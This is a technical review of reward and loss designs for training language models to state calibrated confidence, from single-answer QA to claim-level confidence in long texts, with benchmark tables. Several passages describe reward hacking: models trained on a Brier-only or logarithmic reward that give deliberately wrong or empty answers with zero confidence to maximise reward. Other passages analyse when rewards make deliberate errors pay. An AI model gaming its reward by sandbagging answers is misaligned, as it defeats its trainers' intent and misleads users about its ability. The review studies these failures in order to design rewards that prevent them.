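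In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used binary rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. After training, the model answered 63.0% of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that always said "100%" would get the same ECE and AUROC. Training had lowered the ECE from 0.53 by raising accuracy from 39.7% towards the stated confidence. On six other question sets, accuracy barely changed, and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

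The pattern is weaker in a newer model. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a binary reward. On eight sets of general questions, its accuracy fell from 45.4% to 43.9% and its ECE rose from 0.469 to 0.515. If nearly all of that error is overconfidence, its average stated confidence rose from about 92% to 95%. The confidence had little room to rise because Qwen3-8B is already a reasoning model.

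### Deriving a better reward

Kalai and colleagues subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, which removes the incentive to guess when the chance of being right is below a single cut-off *t*. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers only when its chance of being right is above whatever cut-off the question states. An auditor can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates at different cut-offs. A stated confidence determines whether to answer at every cut-off, so one can build a reward for it by averaging the penalty scheme over all cut-offs.

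Let *p* be the confidence that the model states. First multiply the scheme by 1 − *t*, so that a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*. This makes the stakes smaller but leaves the cut-off where it was. Then suppose that an examiner draws *t* at random between 0 and 1 after the model has stated *p*, and counts the answer only if *p* is above *t*. On average, a right answer earns *p* − *p*²/2 and a wrong one loses *p*²/2. Doubling both gives

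reward for a right answer = 2*p* − *p*²

reward for a wrong answer = −*p*²

Damani and colleagues use this reward in their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). A right answer gets one point, and every answer loses its Brier score, the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome. A right answer with stated confidence *p* therefore gets a total reward of 1 − (1 − *p*)², or 2*p* − *p*².

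Now let *q* be the true chance that the answer is right, given what the model has to go on. The expected reward is

*q*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *q*)*p*² = 2*pq* − *p*² = *q*² − (*p* − *q*)²

The last form shows that the reward is highest when the stated confidence *p* equals *q*, where it is *q*². If *q* is 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.36, stating 0.9 earns 0.27 and stating 1 earns 0.20. Underconfidence lowers the reward as much as overconfidence of the same size, so stating 0.3 also earns 0.27.

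The same formula favours accuracy, because *q*² grows with *q*. When the stated confidence is correct, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, and one with a 30% chance has an expected reward of 0.09. A deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence gets 0.

That last case is why the point for a right answer matters. Without it, the best a model can expect from an answer is −*q*(1 − *q*), which is −0.24 for a *q* of 0.6 but 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong. Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier term alone, and it ended up giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of zero. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.00, the best possible, but its accuracy was also 0.00.

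One full point is also the smallest bonus that works with the Brier score. With half a point, the expected reward at the correct confidence is *q*² − *q*/2, which is negative when *q* is between 0 and 0.5. On such questions, the model would earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence than by making an honest attempt. Even with the full point, improving on hard questions adds little reward. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01. A binary reward would add 0.1 in both cases.

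### RLCR in practice

An RLCR output contains reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with that answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The model writes 32 outputs for each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question originally came with two relevant paragraphs among several irrelevant ones. They removed both relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third, so that the model would often have to guess. The table compares RLCR with binary training and with a method that takes more compute, in which a second model of the same size learns to predict whether the first one's answers are right.

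| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Binary reward and a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA and raised it a little elsewhere, so the low weight on hard questions did no visible harm. The main result, a fall in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, makes the method look better than it is. A model with RLCR's accuracy that stated "62%" for every answer would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.24, only slightly worse than RLCR's 0.21. Most of the improvement on HotpotQA therefore comes from the model no longer stating "100%". The AUROC of 0.69 shows that the model also learned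 to tell some of its right answers from its wrong ones.

The six other datasets are the harder test, and an ECE of 0.21 on them is still large. Results also differ between these datasets in ways the average doesn't show. On CommonsenseQA, which all the models answered with about 90% accuracy, the overconfident binary-trained model looks well calibrated because its usual stated confidence of 85% to 100% happens to match that accuracy.

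Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training with two other models. OLMo-2-7B did about as well as Qwen2.5-7B, with an ECE of 0.09, compared with 0.38 after binary training. Qwen3-8B improved much less, with its ECE falling from 0.36 to 0.23 on HotpotQA and from 0.29 to 0.17 on the other question sets. Accuracy stayed within about 1.5 points of the binary-trained model in every case.

The reward improves calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty does. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, while its output shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the binary-trained model to write the same kind of analysis only lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. A developer who wants shorter outputs could drop the analysis and keep most of the improvement in calibration.

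A model's stated confidences should also be consistent with each other. If only one answer to a question can be right, the model's confidences in its different answers should add up to no more than 1. After RLCR, the sums clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on other question sets. The model therefore still gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other, though less so than after binary training.

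On mathematics, RLCR reached an ECE of 0.10 against 0.26 for binary training, with nearly the same accuracy (72.7% and 72.9%). But its written analyses were generic and rarely referred to particular steps of the solution. To improve them, Damani and colleagues first finetuned the model on 500 better analyses written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. This lowered ECE to 0.08 on mathematics and to 0.18 elsewhere, but accuracy outside mathematics dropped to 43.8%, seven points below plain RLCR. Most of this drop came from a formatting habit learned on mathematics, not from the better calibration. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

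### Scoring the confidence alone

Rewarding Doubt instead protects accuracy by rewarding only the model's stated confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. The model writes its answer first, and training treats that answer as fixed, so the model can't earn a higher reward by answering badly.

The reward is the logarithmic score, log *p* for a right answer and log(1 − *p*) for a wrong one, with *p* between 0 and 1. Its expected value, *q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), is also highest at *p* = *q*. Near certainty, its penalty for wrong answers rises much faster than the Brier penalty. A wrong answer stated with 90% confidence loses 2.3 and one stated with 99% loses 4.6, whereas the Brier penalty only goes from 0.81 to 0.98. At 100% the logarithmic loss would be infinite, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues move confidences of 0 and 1 slightly inwards before computing it.

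Because this loss has no upper limit, no fixed bonus for right answers can outweigh it. Suppose a developer replaced the Brier term in RLCR with the logarithmic one. The expected reward at the correct confidence would be *q* + *q* log *q* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *q*), which is negative for *q* between 0 and about 0.65. On questions that the model has less than about a 65% chance of getting right, it would get a higher expected reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

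Damani and colleagues built a small task to test whether a model trained with the logarithmic reward would learn to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. The model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and has to predict the next one, or it can give an invalid answer. With the logarithmic reward, it gave the invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. With the Brier reward, it kept making predictions and got 34.4% right, with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the logarithmic reward didn't learn to answer wrongly on purpose. It reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, slightly worse than ordinary RLCR on both. The logarithmic reward does favor deliberate errors, but a model has to happen to make one during training before it can learn to exploit them, and the prompt in the small task offered that option.

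Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA and tested it on two sets of multiple-choice questions it hadn't been trained on, one medical and one about common sense.

| | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.586 | 0.859 | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| MedQA | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.508 | 0.665 | 50.7% | 51.6% |
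| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.543 | 0.639 | 68.6% | 71.6% |

Accuracy stayed about the same, as expected when the answers themselves are not rewarded. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of 0.859 was higher than the 0.821 from agreement between repeated samples and the 0.817 from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The probe had a marginally lower ECE on TriviaQA but transferred poorly to CommonsenseQA, where its ECE was 0.482.

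Rewarding Doubt transferred better to other datasets, but unevenly. On CommonsenseQA its ECE was no better than the untrained model's, though its confidence ranked the answers better. ECE also varied among the four other models that Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained, even on TriviaQA itself. After training, it was 0.026 for Llama-3.1-8B but 0.148 for the small Qwen-2.5-3B. That Qwen model nevertheless had the best AUROC of all, 0.907. Its confidence scores ranked the answers very well but were too high or too low overall. A developer could correct this afterwards with held-out questions, as some of the supervised methods do.

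They also trained on QAMPARI, whose questions have several right answers, and had the model state a confidence for each answer. ECE fell from 0.532 to 0.082. Only about a quarter of the answers were right, so the model had to learn that low confidence was usually appropriate.

Fixing the answer isn't clearly better than rewarding it together with the confidence. Damani and colleagues tried a comparable version with the Brier score, rewarding only the analysis and the confidence. The model kept its accuracy on HotpotQA (62.0%) but had an AUROC of 0.53, against 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that a model already trained with a binary reward may be a bad starting point because its outputs have become too uniform. They also mention that the two rewards may reinforce each other when training combines them.

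A third kind of reward doesn't use a stated confidence and gives a fixed score for abstaining. Reinforced Hesitation belongs to this family, and Damani and colleagues tested a scheme from it that gives 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Guessing then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 50%. When they later forbade the trained model to abstain and asked for its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31. That result is unsurprising, since the reward only trains the model to judge whether an answer's chance of being right is above or below 50%.

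### Earlier rewards: SaySelf and LACIE

Researchers had used the Brier score to train language models before RLCR. In SaySelf, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model first learned from examples that included a written reflection on its uncertainty and a confidence based on agreement between samples. It was then trained with a Brier reward that had no separate point for a right answer. Training with the Brier term alone led to a collapse in Damani and colleagues' experiment, and they expect this risk to be greater for larger models. Their result does not show that SaySelf also collapsed, and SaySelf's tasks did not involve long reasoning.

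LACIE, by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), scores an answer by its effect on a listener instead of by a stated confidence number. One model, the speaker, answers questions. A second model, the listener, judges from the wording of each answer how confident the speaker seems, and so whether to accept it. An answer scores well if it is right and the listener accepts it, or if it is wrong and the listener rejects it. The speaker then trains on pairs of better and worse answers with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other.

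An advantage of this design is that it covers everything that makes an answer sound confident, including hedges and an authoritative tone, which a Brier reward leaves out. The drawback is that the speaker learns to suit a particular simulated listener. If people read "probably" differently from that listener, LACIE teaches the wrong usage. The signal is also coarser than a scoring rule, because the listener accepts or rejects each answer at a single cut-off, as in the abstention reward above. Nothing in it directly requires that "70%" be right 70% of the time. Bani-Harouni and colleagues quote LACIE's published TriviaQA results, an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.72, which are much worse than their own on the same dataset.

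A scoring rule could also train a model to be faithful, meaning that its stated confidence *p* matches its own consistency. This would mean replacing the outcome in the Brier penalty with *s*, the share of repeated samples that agree with the answer. The penalty (*p* − *s*)² is smallest at *p* = *s*, and computing it requires no answer key. This reward would need the same safeguard as the others, because a model could make its answers perfectly consistent by always giving the same trivial one.

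### ConfTuner: a loss for the confidence token

Reinforcement learning only learns from confidences that the model happens to state. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, score all the possible ones at once. Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers a question, and a program checks whether the answer is right (*y* = 1) or wrong (*y* = 0).
2. After the words "Confidence:", the training code reads the probabilities that the model assigns to the numbers from 0 to 100 and rescales them to add up to 1. Call the probability of the number *i* its weight, *w*ᵢ.
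3. The loss is the average squared error over all these numbers, each counted by its weight.

loss = Σ *w*ᵢ (*y* − *i*/100)²

If the answer is wrong and the model puts half its weight on "20" and half on "80", the loss is half of 0.04 plus half of 0.64, or 0.34. Moving all the weight to "20" lowers the loss to 0.04. Neighbouring numbers have almost the same loss, unlike in ordinary supervised finetuning.

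Averaged over right and wrong outcomes, the loss equals *q*(1 − *q*) plus the weighted average of (*i*/100 − *q*)². The first term doesn't depend on the confidence, so the loss is lowest when all the weight is on the number nearest to *q*. Li and colleagues prove this and call their loss a proper scoring rule for verbalized confidence. The loss needs no estimated targets or repeated sampling.

They trained three small models on HotpotQA and tested them on it and on four other datasets, covering school mathematics, trivia, questions with implicit reasoning steps, and common misconceptions. They also retrained LACIE and SaySelf on the same models. The table gives the ECE on HotpotQA and the mean ECE over the other four datasets.

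| ECE | Llama-3.1-8B: HotpotQA | Other sets | Qwen2.5-7B: HotpotQA | Other sets | Ministral-8B: HotpotQA | Other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| LACIE | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| SaySelf | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| ConfTuner | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

ConfTuner had the lowest ECE in every column, though the comparison is slightly unfair to LACIE, which is trained on a listener's decision rather than for an accurate number. For Llama-3.1-8B, the largest remaining error was on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. ECE there fell from 0.38 to 0.20. This is a real improvement on the kind of question for which Chaudhry and colleagues had to drop their supervised targets, but the model was still far too confident in popular errors.

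The training also carried over from numbers to words. Li and colleagues asked the trained models for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, which they had not been trained to give, and these labels still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than LACIE or SaySelf did. They did so slightly less well than numbers, as one would expect from a scale with three levels.

Qwen2.5-7B is the exception, with an ECE on HotpotQA that was still 0.42 after training. The loss has the same optimum for every model, but a proof about the best possible confidence doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Damani and colleagues used RLCR to bring a model of the same family and size to 0.03 on HotpotQA, but they started from the pretrained version and altered the questions, so the difference may have several causes.

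### Confidence stuck at a few high values

Wang and colleagues suggest that training can fall short because of the confidence prior, their term for the distribution of a model's confidence at the start of training. They sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers clustered at the same high values as the right ones.

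A model that almost never says "40%" gets almost no feedback on saying it. If the phrase has a probability of 1%, then about three groups of 32 outputs in four won't contain it at all. Wang and colleagues show that the expected size of the update shrinks too. For each possible confidence value *i*,

update to value *i* = πᵢ × (*u*ᵢ − *J*)

where πᵢ is the probability that the model states the value, *u*ᵢ is its expected reward and *J* is the average reward over all values. Take an answer with a true chance of 0.4, and a model that states "95%" with a probability of 0.99 and "40%" with a probability of 0.01. Under the Brier score, the update in favour of "40%" is 0.003. If the two values were equally likely, it would be 0.076, or 25 times as large. The more firmly a model is stuck on an overconfident number, the more slowly it moves away.

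The ConfTuner loss has a gradient of the same form, with the weights in place of πᵢ. Training can update the weight on "40%" without sampling that number, but if the weight is tiny, so is the update. That could be why Qwen2.5-7B improved so little, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, it used few distinct confidence values throughout training. Afterwards, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a hard set, than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. They conclude that the model only moved probability between a few frequently used values to get the average right, without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results don't support so strong a claim, because although AUROC stayed flat in their plot of the training run, on the eight mathematics test sets it was 0.824 after RLCR, against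 0.719 for the untrained model.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised finetuning before the reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each question and gives each response a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If 60% of the responses are correct, the correct ones get 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average target still equals the success rate. For many questions, the responses are all correct or all wrong, which puts 61% of the targets at exactly 0 or 1, so Wang and colleagues draw the same number of examples for each target value. They also train the reasoning and the answer only on correct responses, so the model learns low confidence from its errors without learning to repeat them. This may avoid the loss of accuracy that Hager and colleagues saw when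 they added wrong answers to their training set.

| Qwen3-8B, trained on mathematics | Eight maths sets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Eight general sets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Binary reward | 64.2% | 0.732 | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 65.6% | 0.811 | 0.169 | 43.7% | 0.699 | 0.240 |
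| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.713 | 0.182 |
| CalibSFT, then Rewarding Doubt | 67.6% | 0.870 | 0.143 | 45.6% | 0.739 | 0.189 |

These runs also independently test the two older methods under the same conditions. Both clearly beat binary training, but by less than in their original reports. The runs also suggest that it matters little whether training rewards the answer or holds it fixed. RLCR and Rewarding Doubt have nearly the same accuracy, with RLCR having lower ECE on mathematics and Rewarding Doubt having lower ECE elsewhere. RLCR didn't lose accuracy compared with the binary reward, which suggests that learning to state a confidence doesn't seriously interfere with learning to reason.

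CalibSFT alone brought ECE on mathematics as low as RLCR did. On general questions, however, its AUROC was below that of the untrained model, so the model's confidence was lower on average but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adding reinforcement learning fixed this. The combination was best for all five confidence rewards that Wang and colleagues tried, including the newer C3RL. On its own, C3RL had left ECE on general questions at 0.480, no better than without training.

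They also found that AUROC was higher when the model stated its confidence on a finer scale. With CalibSFT and RLCR, AUROC on mathematics was 0.796 for the words "low", "medium" and "high", 0.841 for whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 0.863 for probabilities with two decimals. On general questions it was 0.677, 0.694 and 0.713, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how AUROC is computed, since a model limited to three words must give many right and wrong answers the same confidence. ECE on mathematics also nearly doubled with the words, from 0.086 to 0.159, but the 0.159 depends on which number the evaluator assigns to each word.

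## Stating uncertainty claim by claim in long answers

The methods described so far train a model to give one answer and one confidence. A biography contains many claims, and a single number describes them badly. The model's confidence in the five claims about Tora Lindvik averages 65%, which would be a fair estimate of the share that are right. But if the claims are independent, the chance that all five are right is only 6%. The reader can't tell from either number that the model is nearly sure about Bergen and probably wrong about Tromsø.

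To train a model to state its confidence claim by claim, developers have to separate the claims and find a training target for each one. They can do both with FActScore, a method for checking long texts that Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, each containing one piece of information, and compares every claim with passages from Wikipedia or a web search.

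A statement of confidence also has to apply to the right claim, and ordinary English can leave unclear what a hedge covers. In "I think she was born in Bergen and studied in Copenhagen", the doubt may concern both places or mainly the first. Similarly, "I am 80% sure that she was born in Bergen and studied in Copenhagen" could mean 80% for each claim or 80% for the two together. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that both are true is 64%.

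### Scoring what a reader learns from the text

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, found a way to train on long texts without splitting them. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can then answer related questions with calibrated probabilities. In their example, a doctor reads a case report and later has to diagnose the patient. If the report gives condition A with 60% confidence and mentions B and C as possibilities, the doctor can put 60% on A and divide the rest.

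A paragraph is hard to score, so this definition replaces it with a set of probabilities that a scoring rule can evaluate. If readers can't tell which claim a hedge belongs to, their forecasts get worse and the score falls, so the definition also covers attachment indirectly.

Band and colleagues took trivia questions from TriviaQA and had a larger model turn each one into a request for a paragraph on the subject. They then trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. The first, summary distillation, gets the model into the habit of stating confidence:

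1. For each of 10,000 requests, Llama 2 writes eight paragraphs.
2. Another model, Claude 2, merges them into one paragraph and states a confidence for each claim, based on how many of the eight contain it.
3. Supervised finetuning teaches Llama 2 to write the merged paragraph directly.

This is the agreement method from the section on supervised finetuning, applied to all the claims in a paragraph at once. Eight samples give frequencies only in steps of 12.5 percentage points, and nothing in this stage adjusts them to match how often the claims are correct.

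The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes a paragraph, and a simulated reader uses it to assign a probability to each possible answer to the original trivia question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gives to the right answer. Asking people or Claude to read every paragraph would cost too much, so Band and colleagues trained two smaller models to imitate Claude's readings. One lists the answers in the paragraph, and the other gives each a probability.

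The second model judges each answer separately, so its probabilities can add up to more than 1. A paragraph that presented three conflicting answers at 90% each would then receive almost the full reward if any of them was right. To prevent this, Band and colleagues reduce the reward by five times the distance between the sum and 1, which is 8.5 points for that paragraph. They prove that with any multiplier above 1, the reward is highest when the reader's forecast equals the true probabilities.

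Under the logarithmic reward in the previous section, a model could score well by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. That doesn't work here, because the reward depends on the probability assigned to the right answer, not to the model's own answer. A paragraph that only dismisses a wrong answer assigns no probability to the right one and gets the largest possible penalty. The reward therefore also encourages an unsure model to name several candidates.

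The table compares the two stages with a baseline that Band and colleagues trained on the same questions and rewarded for including the right answer. SciQ has school and college science questions, BioASQ has biomedical ones, and Claude 2 is the reader. For the biographies of 500 people, the figures cover all the objective claims.

| | TriviaQA: accuracy | ECE | SciQ: accuracy | ECE | BioASQ: accuracy | ECE | Biographies: accuracy | ECE |
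|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 63.3% | 0.37 | 56.1% | 0.44 | 38.0% | 0.62 | 39.9% | 0.60 |
| First stage | 61.0% | 0.17 | 54.9% | 0.31 | 38.5% | 0.39 | 44.5% | 0.30 |
| Both stages | 64.7% | 0.11 | 56.9% | 0.21 | 38.9% | 0.34 | 46.8% | 0.27 |

The baseline states no confidence, so Band and colleagues count everything it writes as 100% certain, which makes its ECE equal to its error rate. Comparing the two stages is more informative. Reinforcement learning lowered ECE on every set and also raised accuracy. The model used a wide range of confidences, so it didn't get its low ECE by always stating its average accuracy. But even in 2024, prompting a large model worked about as well. With eight merged paragraphs as examples in its prompt, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.12 on TriviaQA and an accuracy of 80.4%.

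Human readers confirmed the TriviaQA result. On about 1,000 questions, their forecasts had an ECE of 0.12 after both stages, against 0.40 for the baseline. They agreed with Claude more closely on average than on individual paragraphs, where the confidence that people and Claude inferred had a correlation of only 0.63.

The biographies are the most direct test of claim-by-claim confidence, and the result there is weak. The model's ECE was 0.27, whereas putting "47%" after every claim would have given an ECE of 0 at the same accuracy. If nearly all of that error is overconfidence, the model's average stated confidence was about 73%. Training on a different task may have contributed to the error. The reward may have too, because the simulated reader answers only the trivia question behind each paragraph and never scores the other claims.

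In the model's biography of Rory Byrne, a racing car designer, the confidence statements don't always correspond clearly to individual claims. The model gives a single confidence of 75% to his having worked for "Ferrari and McLaren", which is two claims. It is "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland", which sounds cautious but implies that he was born in one of the two, when he was actually born in South Africa. It uses the word "certain" only for his profound impact on Formula 1, which nobody could check.

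### LoGU: admitting which detail is missing

The model in *LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) either states a claim plainly or writes something like "I am not sure when she was born," with no degrees of confidence in between. The second form leaves out the doubtful date, so it is closer to omission with a specific notice than to verbalized uncertainty. But it solves the attachment problem, because the sentence identifies the missing fact.

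LoGU addresses two problems. In uncertainty suppression, the model leaves its doubt unstated. In uncertainty misalignment, it attaches doubt to the wrong claim, such as a fact that it knows. Yang and colleagues build training texts for both from the model's own answers:

1. The model writes a long answer, and GPT-4o splits it into atomic claims and checks them, following FActScore.
2. For a good version, GPT-4o keeps the true claims and rewrites some of the false ones as admissions of ignorance.
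3. For a bad version, it does the opposite, keeping the false claims and rewriting some of the true ones.
4. GPT-4o joins the claims of each version back into fluent text.

The first stage, supervised finetuning on the good versions, addresses suppression. The second stage addresses misalignment by using DPO, as LACIE does, to teach the model to prefer the good version to the original answer and the original to the bad version. With DPO alone, the model didn't learn to express doubt effectively.

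To keep the text readable, Yang and colleagues cap the share of statements that admit uncertainty. With a cap of 20%, an answer with 12 true and 8 false claims gets 3 such statements, a fifth of the resulting 15. By their definition, the good version contains only the true claims and the rewritten ones. The other 5 false claims are left out, so LoGU also trains the model to omit claims without notice.

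The average contents of Mistral-7B's answers show the effect. LongFact covers 38 topics, and WildHallu has questions about things that chatbot users mentioned.

| | Right claims | Wrong claims | Admissions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original | 17.7 | 27.9 | none | 401 |
| Biographies, first stage | 13.6 | 11.4 | 3.8 | 277 |
| Biographies, both stages | 12.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 256 |
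| LongFact, original | 28.4 | 4.6 | none | 283 |
| LongFact, both stages | 21.8 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 278 |
| WildHallu, original | 20.8 | 8.3 | none | 212 |
| WildHallu, both stages | 18.9 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 267 |

The accuracy of the claims in the biographies rose from 38.8% to 65.4%. The training clearly removed information from the biographies, although Yang and colleagues say that it preserves the information in the answers. An average biography went from 45.6 claims to 18.8 claims and 6.3 admissions, so about 20 claims disappeared without replacement. Most of them were false, and the reader may well be better off. Still, most of the improvement comes from omitting claims rather than expressing doubt. On LongFact, where the model was usually right before the training, each answer lost 6.6 correct claims along with 2.5 wrong ones, which few readers would want.

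To see whether the admissions of uncertainty are justified, Yang and colleagues turn each one into a short question and ask the model. If it answers wrongly, the doubt counts as genuine. By this measure, 80.7% of Mistral's admissions in biographies were genuine, but only 54.6% of those on LongFact. The LongFact result is more impressive because it is much further above chance. About 61% of the original claims in the biographies were wrong, so doubts placed at random would have been genuine roughly that often, compared with about 14% of the time on LongFact.

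The training also made the stated doubts more specific. A model only told to express uncertainty tended to write that it had no detailed information about someone's early life, which does little to warn the reader about a wrong date of birth in the next sentence. After training, 26% of the doubts in Mistral's answers and 39% of those in Llama-3-8B's concerned dates.

When Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on Mistral's answers, the final accuracy of its biographies fell slightly, from 71.4% to 69.2%. They conclude that the second stage needs the model's own answers, while the first mostly teaches a way of writing and depends less on where the answers come from. The biography results suggest the opposite, because accuracy after the first stage alone fell much further with Mistral's answers, from 58.5% to 46.8%.

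### LoVeC: a score after every sentence

In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make the model write a whole number from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A program can read these scores easily and match each one to its sentence by position, but the scores don't show which part of a sentence is doubtful. For example, "She was a Norwegian botanist who led an expedition to Greenland in 1931" contains a true claim and a false one. The fact-checker grades such sentences on the same scale from 0 to 10, so a "5" can mean that a sentence is half right or that it has an even chance of being entirely right. Zhang and colleagues chose sentences over atomic claims to avoid the extra step of splitting the text.

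They first finetuned the model on answers with the fact-checker's scores to teach it the format, then compared two ways to continue training. One is DPO on pairs of answers with identical text, where the preferred answer has the fact-checker's scores and the rejected one has random wrong scores. The other is reinforcement learning with the logarithmic score from the previous section, averaged over the sentences of the answer. This reward uses the fact-checker's grade instead of a right-or-wrong label, so the best score to state for a half-right sentence is 5.

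The published code then rescales the reward and raises its magnitude to the power of 1.5, so it is no longer strictly a proper scoring rule. For a sentence with an 80% chance of being right, a stated confidence of about 82% now earns the highest reward, but this makes no difference on a scale of whole numbers.

A more serious concern is that the model can again earn more reward by making deliberate errors. The code adds a bonus for correct sentences, but the bonus is so small that a deliberately false sentence with a score of 0 would still earn more than an honest one with a 60% chance of being right. In practice the model didn't exploit this, and its answers stayed about as long and as accurate as before.

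Zhang and colleagues trained on WildHallu and also tested on biographies. To make the comparison fair, they had each method score the same texts, written by Llama-3-8B. LUQ, the main competing method, samples several long answers and measures how well they agree with each sentence. Rank correlation is 1 if the scores put the sentences in the same order as the fact-checker and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They use a version of ECE adapted to graded correctness.

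| | WildHallu: Brier score | ECE | Rank correlation | Biographies: Brier score | ECE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.209 | 0.241 | 0.01 |
| LUQ | 0.145 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| Supervised finetuning | 0.091 | 0.152 | 0.51 | 0.166 | 0.258 | 0.56 |
| LoVeC, reinforcement learning | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.085 | 0.042 | 0.65 |
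| LoVeC, DPO | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.090 | 0.073 | 0.66 |

On WildHallu, the prompted model had a low ECE of 0.06, but its scores said almost nothing about which sentences were right.

LoVeC is much better calibrated than LUQ but ranks the sentences only slightly better. This makes the calibration result less impressive, since correcting LUQ's scores with a method such as isotonic regression might close much of the gap. LoVeC's clearer advantage is speed. On 792 questions from WildHallu, with Gemma-2-9B on a single A100 processor, it was about 20 times as fast as LUQ. LUQ has to write extra full-length answers and compare them with the original, while LoVeC adds a few tokens to each sentence. But LoVeC has to be trained first, so it saves compute overall only after enough use to offset the training. Zhang and colleagues used about 1,500 GPU hours for the whole project.

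Sampling can still improve confidence scores when a user has the compute for it. Averaging LoVeC's scores with LUQ's raised rank correlation by about 5 points, so agreement between samples contains information that the stated scores lack.

Comparing supervised finetuning with reinforcement learning supports the earlier objection that supervised finetuning treats a confidence score only as a string of tokens. For one false sentence, the supervised model's most likely score was 0, followed by 10. After reinforcement learning, the most likely scores were 2, 3, 4 and 5, in that order, so the model had apparently learned that neighbouring numbers mean similar things.

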